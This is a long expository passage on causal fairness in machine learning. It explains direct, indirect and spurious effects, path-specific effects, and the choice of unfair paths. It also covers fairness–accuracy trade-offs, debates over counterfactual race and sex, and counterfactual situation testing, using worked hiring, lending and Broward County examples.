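The direct and indirect changes together make up the women's total effect of 3/6, which is the change in their positive rate that the earlier identity gives from the PSR and NSR. The switch rates leave out the spurious part because they compare each woman with her counterfactual self, who comes from the same region. Plečko and Bareinboim also describe a decomposition that averages the total effect over the whole population. It needs a spurious term for each group, because either group may differ from the population as a whole.

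A gap near zero can hide large effects. In another simulation by Zhang and Bareinboim, with unobserved common causes, the two groups' outcomes differed by less than one percentage point, although the direct effect was −0.81 and the reversed indirect effect was −0.80. The two almost cancelled because the formula subtracts the reversed indirect effect, so an audit that checked only demographic parity would have missed both.

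### When the parts do not add up

In the basic hiring example, where men and women both have U from 1 to 6, the direct effect is 1/6, and the indirect effect is 2/6 whether it starts from "woman" or from "man". The parts add up in either direction, as they always do in linear models, because undoing a change there has the opposite effect of making it.

With a harsher employer, the direct and indirect effects no longer add up to the total effect. Suppose the employer's classifier accepts men with at least six years of experience and rejects all women. Women's acceptance rate is 0, and it would be 3/6 if they had been men. Changing only the sex entry raises the rate to 1/6, since one woman in six already has six years. Changing only their experience leaves the rate at 0, because the classifier still rejects every woman. The direct and indirect effects therefore add up to 1/6, while the total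 effect is 3/6. The remaining 2/6 comes from women who would be accepted only with both changes.

The order of switching determines whether those 2/6 count as direct or indirect. If the sex entry changes first, the direct part is 1/6 and the indirect part is 2/6. If experience changes first, the whole 3/6 is direct discrimination and the indirect part is zero. Both orders are arithmetically sound, and Zhang and Bareinboim's theorem includes a formula for each. The formula for the first order starts from the women, and the formula for the second uses the men as the reference group.

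So the employer's lawyer could say that two thirds of the gap comes from experience, while the women's lawyer could say that none of it does. The disagreement becomes clearer if each side says what should replace the rule. If the employer treated all applicants as it now treats men, it would hire 1/6 of the women and 3/6 of the men, leaving a gap of 2/6. If it treated all applicants as it now treats women, it would hire nobody, and the gap would be zero. The women presumably want the first reform, and changing the sex entry first predicts its result. But calling the remaining 2/6 "indirect" doesn't excuse the present rule, which rejects every woman regardless of experience.

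*Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis* (2024) avoids the choice by giving interactions their own terms. If both effects were measured from the women's starting point, the harsh employer's gap would consist of a direct part of 1/6, an indirect part of zero and an interaction of 2/6. This describes the situation better but requires more terms. Including a spurious part gives three main effects, three pairwise interactions and one three-way interaction.

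The direct and indirect parts can add up to the total even when the two changes interact. In the table of six kinds of women, changing the sex entry first flips the decision for U = 5, and then changing experience flips it for U = 3 and 4. In the opposite order, changing experience flips it for U = 4 and 5, and then changing the sex entry flips it for U = 3. The direct part averages 1/6 and the indirect part 2/6 in both orders, but the direct part comes from a different woman in each. The two interactions cancel in the averages because the woman with U = 3 needs both changes, while either change alone is enough for the woman with U = 5.

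Published figures also follow different sign conventions. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) subtracts the reversed indirect effect, as Pearl does. *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect, and interventional indirect effect* (2025) measures the indirect effect after the direct switch has taken place, so the direct and indirect effects add. The indirect effect has the same size under both conventions, but a reader who overlooks the sign convention may conclude that a mediator helps the group it harms.

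Zhang and Bareinboim also use the decomposition to compare reforms. In one simulated example, the gap between the groups is 35.2 percentage points. They calculate that it would fall to 27.7 points without the direct part, 30.6 without the indirect part and 12.1 without the spurious part, so they recommend tackling the spurious part. They get these figures by subtracting one part and leaving the others unchanged. This is risky because, as the harsh employer example shows, the effect of removing direct discrimination depends on whether the new rule treats everyone like a man or like a woman.

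### Differences in error rates

The same method can explain why a classifier fails equalized odds, which compares people with the same true outcome. Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Equality of Opportunity in Classification*, define direct, indirect and spurious error rates. Each covers only people with a given true outcome and holds that outcome fixed while the attribute changes. As before, the difference in error rates between the groups equals the direct part minus the reversed indirect and spurious parts.

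In the basic hiring example, suppose again that applicants do the job well if they have at least five years of experience. Among good performers, the classifier wrongly rejects half the women (those with five years, not six) and none of the men. Changing only the sex entry would get the women with five years accepted, so the difference in error rates is entirely direct, but two thirds of the difference in acceptance rates is indirect. An employer could truthfully say that most of the hiring gap comes from experience, even though it wrongly rejects good female applicants only because of the extra point for men.

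Among bad performers, the classifier accepts no men or women, so the disparity is zero, but the decomposition still contains an indirect part of 2/4 and a spurious part of −2/4. The women have one to four years of experience. If they had been men, they would have had three to six, and the classifier would have accepted two of the four. The men who perform badly have a background factor of 1 or 2, since a man with U = 3 already has five years. Selecting people by outcome therefore leaves the men with lower background factors than the women, which creates a spurious part even though the model has no confounder. Zhang and Bareinboim allow for this by adding links between background factors that become correlated when the analyst looks only at people with the same outcome.

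The indirect part of 2/4 is hard to interpret because the definition holds the true outcome fixed, as Pinto and colleagues' generator does. The woman with four years would do the job well if she had a man's six years, but accepting her would still count as an error.

### What a zero direct effect shows

If a classifier never receives the protected attribute, and the causal graph includes all its inputs, the direct effect is zero for every person. Switching the attribute from a to a' while holding W at W(a) changes none of the classifier's inputs, so Ŷ(a', W(a)) equals Ŷ(a). Leaving the attribute out is usually called "fairness through unawareness", and Edström, Barros and colleagues (2026) note in *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* that it removes the effect along the direct path. In law, the absence of a direct effect corresponds to the absence of disparate treatment,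 which Plečko and Bareinboim regard as the minimum requirement of fairness.

The indirect and spurious parts of a disparity can remain even when the direct effect is zero. Suppose the employer in the regional example stops recording sex and accepts everyone with at least six years of experience. It now hires 4/6 of the men and still only 1/6 of the women. The gap has shrunk from 4/6 to 3/6, of which 2/6 is indirect and 1/6 is spurious. Pearl noted that if a law forbids employers to ask about sex, and they have no other way to find it out, the natural indirect effect measured beforehand predicts how much of the effect of sex on hiring will remain.

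The hiring classifier that Black and colleagues tested favoured long-haired applicants because it used long hair as a proxy for being a woman. In a causal graph, the path runs from sex to hair length to the prediction, so the effect is indirect, although many people would see little difference between this and using sex itself. Classifying an effect as indirect does not show that it is acceptable.

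Zhang and Bareinboim's paper on error rates gives an extreme case, based on the Broward County software. In this case, race, prior convictions and a demographic variable are each coded 0 or 1, and the three values match for every person. One classifier predicts reoffending from race alone, another from convictions alone and a third from the demographic variable alone. Among people who do not reoffend, all three wrongly flag everyone in one racial group and nobody in the other. The second and third classifiers never receive race and have a direct effect of zero, but they make the same mistakes as the first.

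An audit can also find a direct effect when the classifier does not receive the attribute, because "direct" means only that the effect bypasses the mediators in the graph. If the classifier receives applicants' first names and the auditor's graph leaves names out, the effect of sex through names will look direct. The same problem arises on a larger scale in analyses of social outcomes. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* examines the Adult dataset, a standard collection of census records, in which women are about 19 percentage points more likely than men to have a low income. It attributes about 16 of those points to a direct effect of gender. No single decision-maker set these incomes, so the 16 points cover every route from gender to income that the graph leaves out. With a classifier, the auditor can check the list of inputs to see whether it receives the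 attribute.

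## Path-specific effects and the choice of unfair paths

The indirect effect covers every mediator in the causal graph. If a hiring classifier uses both experience and hair length, the indirect effect of sex includes its effects through both, although an employer could hardly defend using hair length. A path-specific effect separates them. The auditor picks a set of paths from the protected attribute to the prediction, changes the attribute along those paths only, and measures how the prediction changes. The result depends on which paths the auditor picks, and the auditor can't determine that from the data alone.

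### Changing the attribute along some paths only

A common example is hiring for physically demanding work. In the version in *Learning Individually Fair Classifier with Path-Specific Causal-Effect Constraint* (Chikahara, Sakaue and colleagues, 2021), a classifier h receives an applicant's sex A, qualifications Q, number of children D and physical strength M. Sex can affect the prediction in three ways: directly, through the number of children, and through strength. The paper treats the direct path and the path through children as unfair, because an employer should not reject women over the possibility of having children. It treats the path through strength as fair, because the job requires strength.

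For a woman (A = 0), the audit compares two predictions:

Ŷ(0) = h(0, Q, D(0), M(0))

Ŷ(1, D(1), M(0)) = h(1, Q, D(1), M(0))

The upper line is her actual prediction. The lower line is the prediction for a man with the number of children she would have had as a man but the strength she has as a woman. Her qualifications stay the same because sex does not affect them in this graph.

In general, let π be the chosen set of paths. The path-specific effect of changing the attribute from a to a' is

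PSE(π; a → a') = P(Ŷ(a' along π, a elsewhere) = 1) − P(Ŷ(a) = 1)

If π contains only the direct arrow, this is the natural direct effect. If π contains every path, it is the total effect.

An invented example illustrates the effect of choosing different paths. Suppose that, among equally qualified applicants, the classifier calculates a total by subtracting the number of children an applicant looks after from their strength score and adding one point if the applicant is a man. It accepts applicants with totals of 5 or more. Two women have strength scores of 4 and 5, and each looks after two children. Had they been men, each would have looked after one child and had a strength score three points higher.

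| What changes | Woman with strength 4 | Woman with strength 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 − 2 + 0 = 2, reject | 5 − 2 + 0 = 3, reject |
| Unfair paths only | 4 − 1 + 1 = 4, reject | 5 − 1 + 1 = 5, accept |
| Fair path only | 7 − 2 + 0 = 5, accept | 8 − 2 + 0 = 6, accept |
| All paths | 7 − 1 + 1 = 7, accept | 8 − 1 + 1 = 8, accept |

Both women would have got the job as men, but the audit finds an unfair effect only for the woman with strength 5. The other woman would have been too weak for the job even without the unfair paths. If the auditor had also counted the path through strength as unfair, both rejections would have been unfair.

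Mediators can also affect each other. Suppose that raising children affects strength. The auditor must then judge whether the path from sex through children and strength to the prediction is fair. If it is unfair, the comparison becomes Ŷ(1, D(1), M(0, D(1))), where strength is computed from the woman's actual sex but the number of children she would have had as a man. If it is fair, strength is computed from D(0), her actual number of children, while the classifier still receives D(1). This version is harder to estimate because it uses two different numbers of children for the same person.

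### Choosing paths by choosing variables

Judging every path separately is tedious in a large graph, so some early proposals classify variables instead. Zhang, Wu and Wu (2016), in *A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, use a loan example in which race affects the decision directly, through zip code, and through income. The direct path is direct discrimination. Zip code is a "redlining" attribute, one that the lender can't objectively justify using, and every path through such an attribute is indirect discrimination. The path through income is explainable, since a lender may reasonably refuse a loan to someone who earns too little. Zhang and colleagues measure the direct and indirect effects separately and report discrimination if either exceeds a chosen threshold in either direction. They note that the two effects need not add up to the effect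 along both sets of paths together, as in the harsh employer example.

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) describes two starting points for deciding which paths are unfair. A sceptic objects to every path from the protected attribute unless it passes through a "resolving variable", which the attribute influences in a way the sceptic accepts as non-discriminatory. A benevolent auditor allows every path unless it passes through a "proxy", a variable, such as a name, that tracks the attribute and should not affect the prediction.

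To compare these rules, suppose everyone agrees that zip code is a redlining attribute and a proxy, and that income is a resolving variable, but nobody has classified the applicant's occupation.

| Path from race to the loan decision | Zhang and colleagues | Sceptic | Benevolent auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | unfair | unfair | allowed |
| Through zip code | unfair | unfair | unfair |
| Through income | allowed | allowed | allowed |
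| Through zip code, then income | unfair | allowed | unfair |
| Through occupation | allowed | unfair | allowed |

The rules differ on people whose neighbourhood has held down their income. The sceptic accepts a path that passes through income, whatever came before it, but under the other two rules this path is unfair because it passes through zip code. The three rules also differ on occupation, so an auditor who overlooks a variable has in effect taken a position on it. The benevolent auditor tolerates the direct path because Kilbertus and colleagues have in mind classifiers that detect race through proxies and do not receive it as an input.

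Their formal test for proxy discrimination changes the proxy and not the protected attribute. A classifier passes if setting the proxy P to any value leaves the distribution of predictions unchanged:

P(Ŷ | do(P = p)) = P(Ŷ | do(P = p')) for all p and p'

Here "do" marks an intervention. The test has the advantage that we only have to imagine the applicant with a different zip code, not a different race.

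As with the protected attribute, leaving the proxy out of the inputs may not be enough. If living in a certain district adds 10 points to a person's credit score, a lender that uses the score needs the zip code to subtract those points. Race may still affect the credit score in other ways, which the benevolent auditor permits.

With no resolving variables, the sceptic's rule forbids every path from the attribute to the prediction, which Kilbertus and colleagues describe as a causal analogue of demographic parity. If the true outcome is the only resolving variable, they obtain an analogue of equalized odds. In both cases, the group rates can still differ because of a common cause.

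### Averages and individuals

After choosing the unfair paths, the designer of a classifier can try to remove the effect along them either on average or for each person. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, train the classifier as usual but require the unfair effect, averaged over the population, to stay within chosen limits. They tried this on the Broward County court records, treating the effect of race through prior convictions as fair and the direct effect as unfair. Accuracy was 67.8% without the limits, 66.4% with them, and 64.0% when race was left out of the model.

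The method loses useful information when it classifies new people. Their records come from the unfair world, so Nabi and Shpitser do not use the recorded values of the mediators. In their version of the hiring example, the classifier averages over the possible values of both the number of children and strength. The two women above would therefore get the same prediction, although one is stronger and the job requires strength. Nabi and Shpitser consider some loss of information unavoidable, because using the information "as effectively as possible" makes the prediction discriminatory.

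Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, try to keep more of it. They define a decision as fair to an individual if it would have been the same had the attribute been different along the unfair paths. Their method follows the same three steps as counterfactual fairness, but sets the attribute to a baseline value along the unfair paths only. If "man" is the baseline, the woman with strength 5 becomes an applicant with one child and a man's extra point, and the classifier accepts her. The woman with strength 4 gets the same corrections and is still rejected, but now because of her own strength.

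Chiappa and Gillam predicted high incomes from the Adult census records, treating the direct path from sex and the paths through marital status as unfair. They report an accuracy of 72% for Nabi and Shpitser's method, compared with 82% for an unconstrained model. Their own method reached about 80%, but its accuracy fell to 74% with further training, no better than a dummy classifier.

The individual method needs a better causal model because, to correct one woman's record, the designer must know how many children she would have had as a man, not just the average for men. Chikahara and colleagues note that Chiappa and Gillam's method guarantees individual fairness only if background factors enter the equations in a restricted way, such as by addition. The average effect is easier to estimate, but opposite effects on different people can cancel out. Chikahara and colleagues therefore limit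 the probability that the two predictions differ, which they call the probability of individual unfairness.

### A path set and a conditioning event

The proposals differ in which paths they examine and whose predictions they average. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *PC-Fairness*, turn these two choices into the inputs of a single measure. Let o be the facts that define the people in question. The path-specific counterfactual effect is

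PCE(π; a → a' | o) = P(Ŷ(a' along π, a elsewhere) = 1 | o) − P(Ŷ(a) = 1 | o)

For this choice of π and o, the classifier is fair if the effect is zero. A looser version allows the effect to differ from zero by up to a chosen threshold.

If the two women in the example were the only female applicants, conditioning on sex alone would give an unfair effect of 1/2. Conditioning on their full records gives 0 for one and 1 for the other. Both calculations use the same classifier, causal model and paths.

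Many earlier criteria follow from particular inputs, as Wu and colleagues show:

| Criterion | Paths (π) | Facts held as given (o) |
|---|---|---|
| No total effect | all | none |
| No direct discrimination | direct arrow | none, or the protected attribute |
| No indirect discrimination | those through redlining attributes | none, or the protected attribute |
| No individual direct discrimination | direct arrow | the attribute and all other features |
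| Counterfactual fairness | all | the attribute and all other features |
| Equal counterfactual error rates | direct or indirect | the attribute and the true outcome |

The table also shows that nobody had studied individual indirect discrimination, which combines the paths through redlining attributes with a person's full record. Wu and colleagues suggest that it is hard to define and estimate, but its definition takes one line in their notation.

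*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) uses a similar definition but starts from each person's actual group. In its example, a university might want to admit the same share of applicants from a racial group if their race were changed only along the path through education and test scores. Test scores are on the suspect path here, whereas the strength test in the hiring example is on the permitted path.

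### Who decides that a path is acceptable

Nabi and Shpitser call the choice of paths a "domain specific issue". A fitness test may be appropriate for construction workers but not for accountants, so the path from gender through the test to the hiring decision may be fair in one job and discriminatory in the other. Somebody who knows the job or has authority over it must therefore make the judgment, and drawing the graph does not by itself qualify a data scientist to make it.

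The usual argument for permitting a path is business necessity, the idea in US law that an employer may use a criterion that disadvantages a protected group if the job requires it. Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, observe that earlier work required the effect along a forbidden path to be zero but set no limit on the effect along a permitted one. They propose that the effect along a permitted path should equal the effect along the same path in the true outcome. For example, if differences in strength make men 10 percentage points more likely than women to succeed in the job, the classifier's predictions may differ by 10 points through strength, but not by 20.

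This rule prevents a classifier from exaggerating a real difference, but it relies on the recorded outcome. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) warn in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* that the record may be biased, as when police are more likely to decide unfairly that members of minorities have violated their parole. A classifier that matches such a record reproduces the bias along the permitted path.

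The mediator can also reflect earlier discrimination. Chiappa and Gillam regard the effect of gender through the choice of department at Berkeley as "not unfair". Loftus and colleagues object to stopping there, and quote the original analysis, which said women were "shunted by their socialisation and education" toward crowded and poorly funded fields. Applicants had some control over where they applied, but none over the gender norms they grew up with or the scarcity of role models.

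The two sides are partly answering different questions. Business necessity concerns whether the decision-maker needs the information, while the reply from Loftus and colleagues concerns how the differences arose and whether the people affected could have avoided them. An employer may need strong workers even if girls had fewer chances to train, in which case the path is defensible for the employer but still unjust for society. A university is less able to use this argument because it helps to decide how many places each department offers. An auditor can report the effect through department separately and let readers judge it, which is more informative than calling the path fair and omitting it from the results.

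### Paths through common causes

Every path in these sets begins with an arrow out of the protected attribute, so the sets exclude the spurious part of a disparity. Zhang and colleagues assume that nothing in the graph causes the attribute or shares a cause with it, which means the disparity has no spurious part.

Plečko and Bareinboim instead apply the same test to the spurious part as to the others. It must be zero unless business necessity permits it, in which case it must match the spurious part in the true outcome. One reason to include it is that auditors disagree about which variables are mediators. Zip code is a mediator in Zhang and colleagues' loan example, where race affects it, but Plečko and Bareinboim list it among their examples of confounders. If spurious effects were exempt, a lender could excuse redlining by redrawing the arrow from race to zip code so that zip code counts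 as a confounder.

The argument against counting a spurious path as unfair is that nobody's decision depends on the protected attribute along it. In the earlier simulation of a company that hires on education, changing an applicant's religion would never change the decision, yet closing the spurious path would force the company to disregard education. The business necessity test can address this problem, since the company could argue that the job requires education.

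Plečko and Bareinboim apply the test to the Broward County data. They imagine a court that lets the risk software reflect differences in age and sex between racial groups but forbids direct and indirect effects of race. The figures below are contributions to the gap between non-White and White defendants, in percentage points, signed so that a positive number means a higher rate for non-White defendants.

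| Part of the gap | In recorded reoffending | In the software's predictions | Court's requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −0.1 | 6.0 | zero |
| Indirect | 5.1 | 7.7 | zero |
| Spurious | 3.2 | 3.8 | match recorded reoffending |

The software fails on the direct and indirect parts but passes on the spurious part, where the difference between 3.8 and 3.2 is within the margin of error. If the court had also permitted the indirect effect, the target would have been 5.1 points instead of zero, and the estimate for the software would still have been 2.6 points too high. Plečko and Bareinboim acknowledge that their choice of permitted paths was arbitrary.

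### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Plečko and Bareinboim link direct effects to disparate treatment and indirect effects to disparate impact, in which a practice that looks neutral harms a protected group. These links are a useful guide, but the legal and causal categories aren't identical.

Disparate treatment usually depends on intent. An employer who selects on hair length in order to hire fewer women is intentionally treating women differently, even though the path is indirect. An auditor can also find a direct effect only because the graph leaves out a mediator. A disparate impact claim normally begins with a gap between groups, and the claimant does not have to prove that the protected attribute caused it, so a spurious gap can also support a claim.

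Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the main US statute on employment discrimination. Once a claimant shows that a practice has a disparate impact, the employer must show that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The claimant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. An executive order cannot repeal the disparate-impact provision, which Congress added to Title VII in 1991.

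### The accuracy cost of closing a path

Whether an alternative is realistic depends partly on how much accuracy it would lose. According to Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, the European Court of Justice has in some rulings accepted that a practice was justified because abandoning it would lose enough accuracy. They propose a way to measure this loss for each path.

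Let F be the set of effects that a predictor must remove, and let Ŷ[F] be the most accurate predictor that removes them while matching the true outcome along the remaining paths. The path-specific excess loss of going from F to a larger set F' is the increase in the average prediction error:

PSEL(F → F') = E[L(Ŷ[F'], Y)] − E[L(Ŷ[F], Y)]

Here Y is the true outcome and L is a measure of error, such as the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome. Removing the direct, indirect and spurious effects one after another divides the total loss into three parts.

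The size of each part depends on the order. Suppose an employer uses a linear model to predict performance ratings for equal numbers of men and women. Managers rate men 2 points higher for the same experience. Men also have 2 more years of experience on average, and each year adds 1 point to the rating. Within each sex, experience has a variance of 1.

| Order of removal | Cost of the direct path | Cost of the indirect path | Total |
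|---|---|---|---|
| Direct first | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Indirect first | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Average | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Closing a path second appears to increase the loss more because the other path can no longer be used to predict the difference between the sexes. Three effects can be removed in six orders, and Plečko and Bareinboim average over all of them. This average is the Shapley value, a standard way to divide a total among its contributors.

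They then divide the reduction in the gap between groups by the average loss. In the example, closing either path narrows the gap by 2 points, so the ratio is 2/2 = 1 for the direct path and 2/3 for the indirect one. Closing the direct path therefore gives the employer more equality for each unit of lost accuracy.

But a large loss of accuracy is not always a good reason to leave a path open. The managers favour men, so part of the lost accuracy is a failure to predict their bias. Another part comes from how the measure defines a closed path. To remove the indirect effect, the linear model has to ignore experience altogether, including differences among women and among men. Chiappa and Gillam's correction would subtract only the men's two-year advantage, which would reduce the total loss of accuracy from 5 to 4. Plečko and Bareinboim's definition excludes that solution because it requires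 the direct and indirect effects each to be zero, and the correction offsets a positive indirect effect with a negative direct one.

The analysis of 2018 US census data predicted salaries, with gender as the protected attribute. Closing the indirect path reduced accuracy the most, while closing the direct path gave the best ratio. For the Broward County data, accuracy meant how well a predictor ranks people who reoffend above people who don't. Closing the indirect path lowered this measure by about 12 percentage points and the gap between racial groups by 5 points. Closing the spurious path lowered accuracy by about 6 points and the gap by 3. Closing the direct path had almost no effect on accuracy, which fits the earlier finding that race had no detectable direct effect on recorded reoffending. The 6-point direct effect of race on the software's predictions is therefore hard to defend on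 grounds of accuracy.

By this ratio, closing the spurious path is slightly better than closing the indirect path, although the spurious path is the only one the imagined court allowed to stay open. A court can use the ratio to see what it would give up with each choice, but not to decide which differences between people a decision-maker is entitled to use.

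## What it means to suppose that a person had another race or sex

Every measure so far requires switching the protected attribute from one value to the other. In an equation this means replacing a 0 with a 1, but its meaning in the world is less clear. Some philosophers and legal scholars argue that switching a person's race or sex has no coherent meaning, because a person's schooling, neighbourhood and treatment by others are part of what it is to have a race or a sex. If they are right, a switch rate has no clear meaning, even when it is calculated precisely.

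### The objection, premise by premise

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, makes the argument about race, mainly in policing and prosecution. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, apply it to sex and to causal graphs. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A causal model treats each arrow as a separate mechanism, which someone could in principle change without disturbing the rest. This assumption, known as modularity, is what allows an auditor to change sex while holding experience fixed.
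2. Race and sex are social positions as well as bodily traits. They partly consist of things that a causal graph shows as their effects, such as where people live, what their teachers encourage them to study and how strangers treat them.
3. A thing can't stay the same while someone changes what it consists of, and it can't change while everything it consists of stays the same.
4. So once the auditor holds schooling, neighbourhood and treatment fixed, no separate cause called race or sex remains to change.

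The argument depends on the difference between causing something and being part of it. A rock that breaks a window exists before the window breaks and apart from it. But August doesn't cause summer in the northern hemisphere, because it is by definition one of the summer months. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main example is religion. It would be odd to ask for the effect of being Catholic apart from the Pope, Sunday Mass and belief in the resurrection, since Catholicism wouldn't exist without them. They think people make the same mistake when they draw the usual graph of the Berkeley admissions, with an arrow from sex to choice of department. The arrow implies that being a woman would mean the same thing in a world where nobody thought of mathematics as a male subject.

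An auditor could avoid the problem by defining race only by its non-social parts, such as skin colour. Kohler-Hausmann replies that the counterfactual would then miss what is wrong with discrimination. An employer who turns away people with freckles may be irrational or unkind, but freckles have never determined where people could live or which schools they could attend. She calls discrimination a "thick" ethical concept, meaning that the word both describes and condemns an act, as "brutality" does. Using it properly therefore requires an account of what race is in a particular society and a moral view of how people should be treated given that account.

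Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, reach a similar conclusion by comparing theories of race. An auditor has nothing to change if races do not exist, and can't separate race from its history if history and political power created it. Only the theory that race is a biological trait clearly lets the auditor suppose that a person had another race, and Kasirzadeh and Smart consider that theory scientifically outdated. They add that "the same person with another race" is vague. If a university rejects a Latina applicant, for example, her counterfactual self could have the same grades, or the grades that the same effort would have earned at a better school, and the university might admit one version and reject the other. They want users of such counterfactuals to state which theory of race they assume, what they hold fixed and why.

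The objection is weaker for a single applicant than for a whole population. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that a particular Catholic can skip Mass and still be a Catholic, and that a researcher could describe such a candidate to an employer. But they argue that Catholicism itself would be different if no Catholic went to Mass. A switch rate changes one person at a time and leaves the rest of society as it is, so the categories keep their present meaning. The objection is stronger against forecasts of large reforms. If as many women as men applied to study mathematics, admissions staff might stop thinking of it as a male subject, and an estimate based on their present behaviour would then be wrong.

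### Replies to the objection

Marcellesi (2013), who defends the view that race is a cause, imagines an experiment that changes a foetus's genes so that the child will have a different race in the biological sense. Taken literally, this implies that race is not a social position. But a constructivist, someone who thinks that society creates racial categories, could accept a modified version in which the genes change only the child's appearance and other people then assign the child a race on that basis. Nothing after birth is held fixed, so there is no need to separate race from schooling or neighbourhood. However, the experiment answers a different question from the one most complainants ask. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, points out that someone turned down for a job last week is not asking about a whole life as a person of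 another race. After such a life, she would probably not have applied for that job.

Greiner and Rubin (2011) move the intervention from the applicant to the decision-maker. They ask what an employer would have done after perceiving a different race at first contact with the applicant. On this view, the applicant's race does not have to change, and the auditor can hold the applicant's past fixed because this employer did not shape it. The proposal fits classifiers well, since the entry for race or sex in a classifier's input is the closest equivalent to an employer's perception.

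Studying perceived race leaves earlier disadvantage out of the analysis. Weinberger notes that perceived race can't simply replace race in a causal graph, because an employer's perception today doesn't explain the applicant's qualifications. Kohler-Hausmann also doubts that perceived race can change while everything else stays the same. After decades of segregated schooling, an employer may assume that a Black applicant's diploma comes from a worse school, and so read the same line on a résumé differently. Greiner and Rubin's defenders can answer that this assumption is one of the effects of perceiving race and belongs in the estimate. The dispute has legal consequences. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann write in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (2024) that researchers commonly equate the effect of perceived race with disparate treatment, so such studies could establish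 or discredit a claim in court.

Weinberger prefers to say that experimenters change a signal of race, such as the name on a résumé, and so also denies that the test has to change race itself. The experimenter picks the name at random, so within the experiment it gives no information about any real applicant, but the employer still reads it as a sign of race because names do carry that information elsewhere. Someone then has to show that the name signals race and not, for example, social class, and Weinberger accepts that this is partly a sociological and moral question. The approach is designed for cases where a person or institution detects someone's race, so it leaves out much of the discrimination that works through proxies such as zip codes.

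Sen and Wasow (2016) challenge the premise about parts and wholes more directly. They describe race as a "bundle of sticks" and suggest that researchers change one stick at a time, such as a name, a dialect or a neighbourhood. Kohler-Hausmann answers that a stick may have different effects outside the bundle. That is possible, and it is a reason to generalise cautiously from an experiment, but the experiment still measures what the decision-maker did.

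Weinberger's more modest reply is that a test for discrimination can work whether or not race is socially constructed, just as a thermometer worked before anyone knew what heat was. This accepts most of the objection but denies that it makes counterfactual tests useless. The auditor must then accept that the counterfactual alone won't show that a difference in treatment is wrong. Kohler-Hausmann imagines a man and a woman who apply for a job with identical résumés, wearing identical skirts. If the employer rejects only the man, the counterfactual is the same whatever people think of dress codes, but they will disagree about whether the rejection is sex discrimination.

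In practice, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Kohler-Hausmann accepts that résumé experiments can provide evidence of discrimination. She thinks they persuade because most people already believe that applicants with the same credentials deserve the same treatment. An auditor can accept her explanation and state that moral premise openly, as they can when choosing which causal paths count as unfair.

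### Changing one thing, or everything that follows from it

Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, reply that the critics overlook what structural causal models can do. They distinguish changing the attribute while holding everything else equal (*ceteris paribus*) from also changing whatever would have followed from the attribute (*mutatis mutandis*). These two operations match the two ways of treating experience in the hiring example. Counterfactual fairness is the second operation, though Kasirzadeh and Smart take it to be the first.

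This answers the complaint that counterfactuals ignore the social consequences of race and sex, but not the complaint about modularity, because the model still needs an arrow from sex to experience. Someone who thinks that a woman's career is part of what her sex means will object to that arrow even if the effect assigned to it is accurate.

Alvarez and Ruggieri build the second operation into situation testing, a legal method that data analysts have adapted for records of past decisions. To test whether a bank discriminated against a woman, the ordinary version finds the k women and the k men whose finances are most similar to hers. It then compares how often the bank rejected each group:

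Δp = (share of the similar women rejected) − (share of the similar men rejected)

The test flags her case if Δp exceeds a chosen tolerance. Counterfactual situation testing keeps the same group of women but chooses the men differently. It first uses a causal model to calculate the finances she would have had as a man, then finds the k men most similar to that record. In one example, a woman with a salary of $35,000 and a balance of $7,048 would have had a salary of $50,796 and a balance of $13,852 as a man. The comparison still uses real decisions about other applicants, so it gives some indication of whether her case is part of a pattern.

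They tried both versions on 5,000 simulated loan applicants, of whom 1,712 were women. In the simulation, being a woman lowered a person's salary by $15,000 on average and also lowered her balance. The bank never saw the applicant's sex and approved a loan if the salary plus five times the balance exceeded $225,000. With 15 people in each group and a tolerance of zero, the ordinary test flagged 55 women and the counterfactual test flagged 288, including all 55.

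| | Similar women | Men similar to her | Men similar to her counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| **55 women flagged by both tests** | | | |
| Share rejected | 59% | 15% | 0% |
| Average salary | $94,372 | $96,182 | $106,570 |
| **233 women flagged only by the counterfactual test** | | | |
| Share rejected | 92% | 99% | 5% |
| Average salary | $86,332 | $85,911 | $96,898 |

The ordinary test compares the 233 women with men who have similar finances, and the bank rejects nearly everyone in both groups. The counterfactual test instead compares the women with men who have the finances these women would have had if they had been men, and the bank approves nearly all of those men.

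A bank that ignores sex must give a man and a woman with identical finances the same decision, so all 55 cases are false alarms as evidence that the bank used sex directly. The ordinary test flagged them because the nearest men earned about $1,800 more on average and had slightly higher balances, which was enough to lift their average total from just below the bank's threshold to just above it. Of the 55 false alarms, 44 were statistically significant.

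Whether the other 233 women have a complaint depends on whether the bank may rely on salaries that reflect unequal opportunities. Alvarez and Ruggieri have in mind indirect discrimination under European Union law, which is similar to disparate impact. They describe a flagged case as initial evidence that the parties would still have to argue over in court.

The number of flagged cases also differs from the number of flips. According to the causal model, 376 women would have switched from rejection to approval. When Alvarez and Ruggieri added each woman and her counterfactual to the two groups, the test flagged all 376 and another 44 who would not have switched in this way. With a tolerance of zero, a single extra rejection among the similar women can be enough for the test to flag a case.

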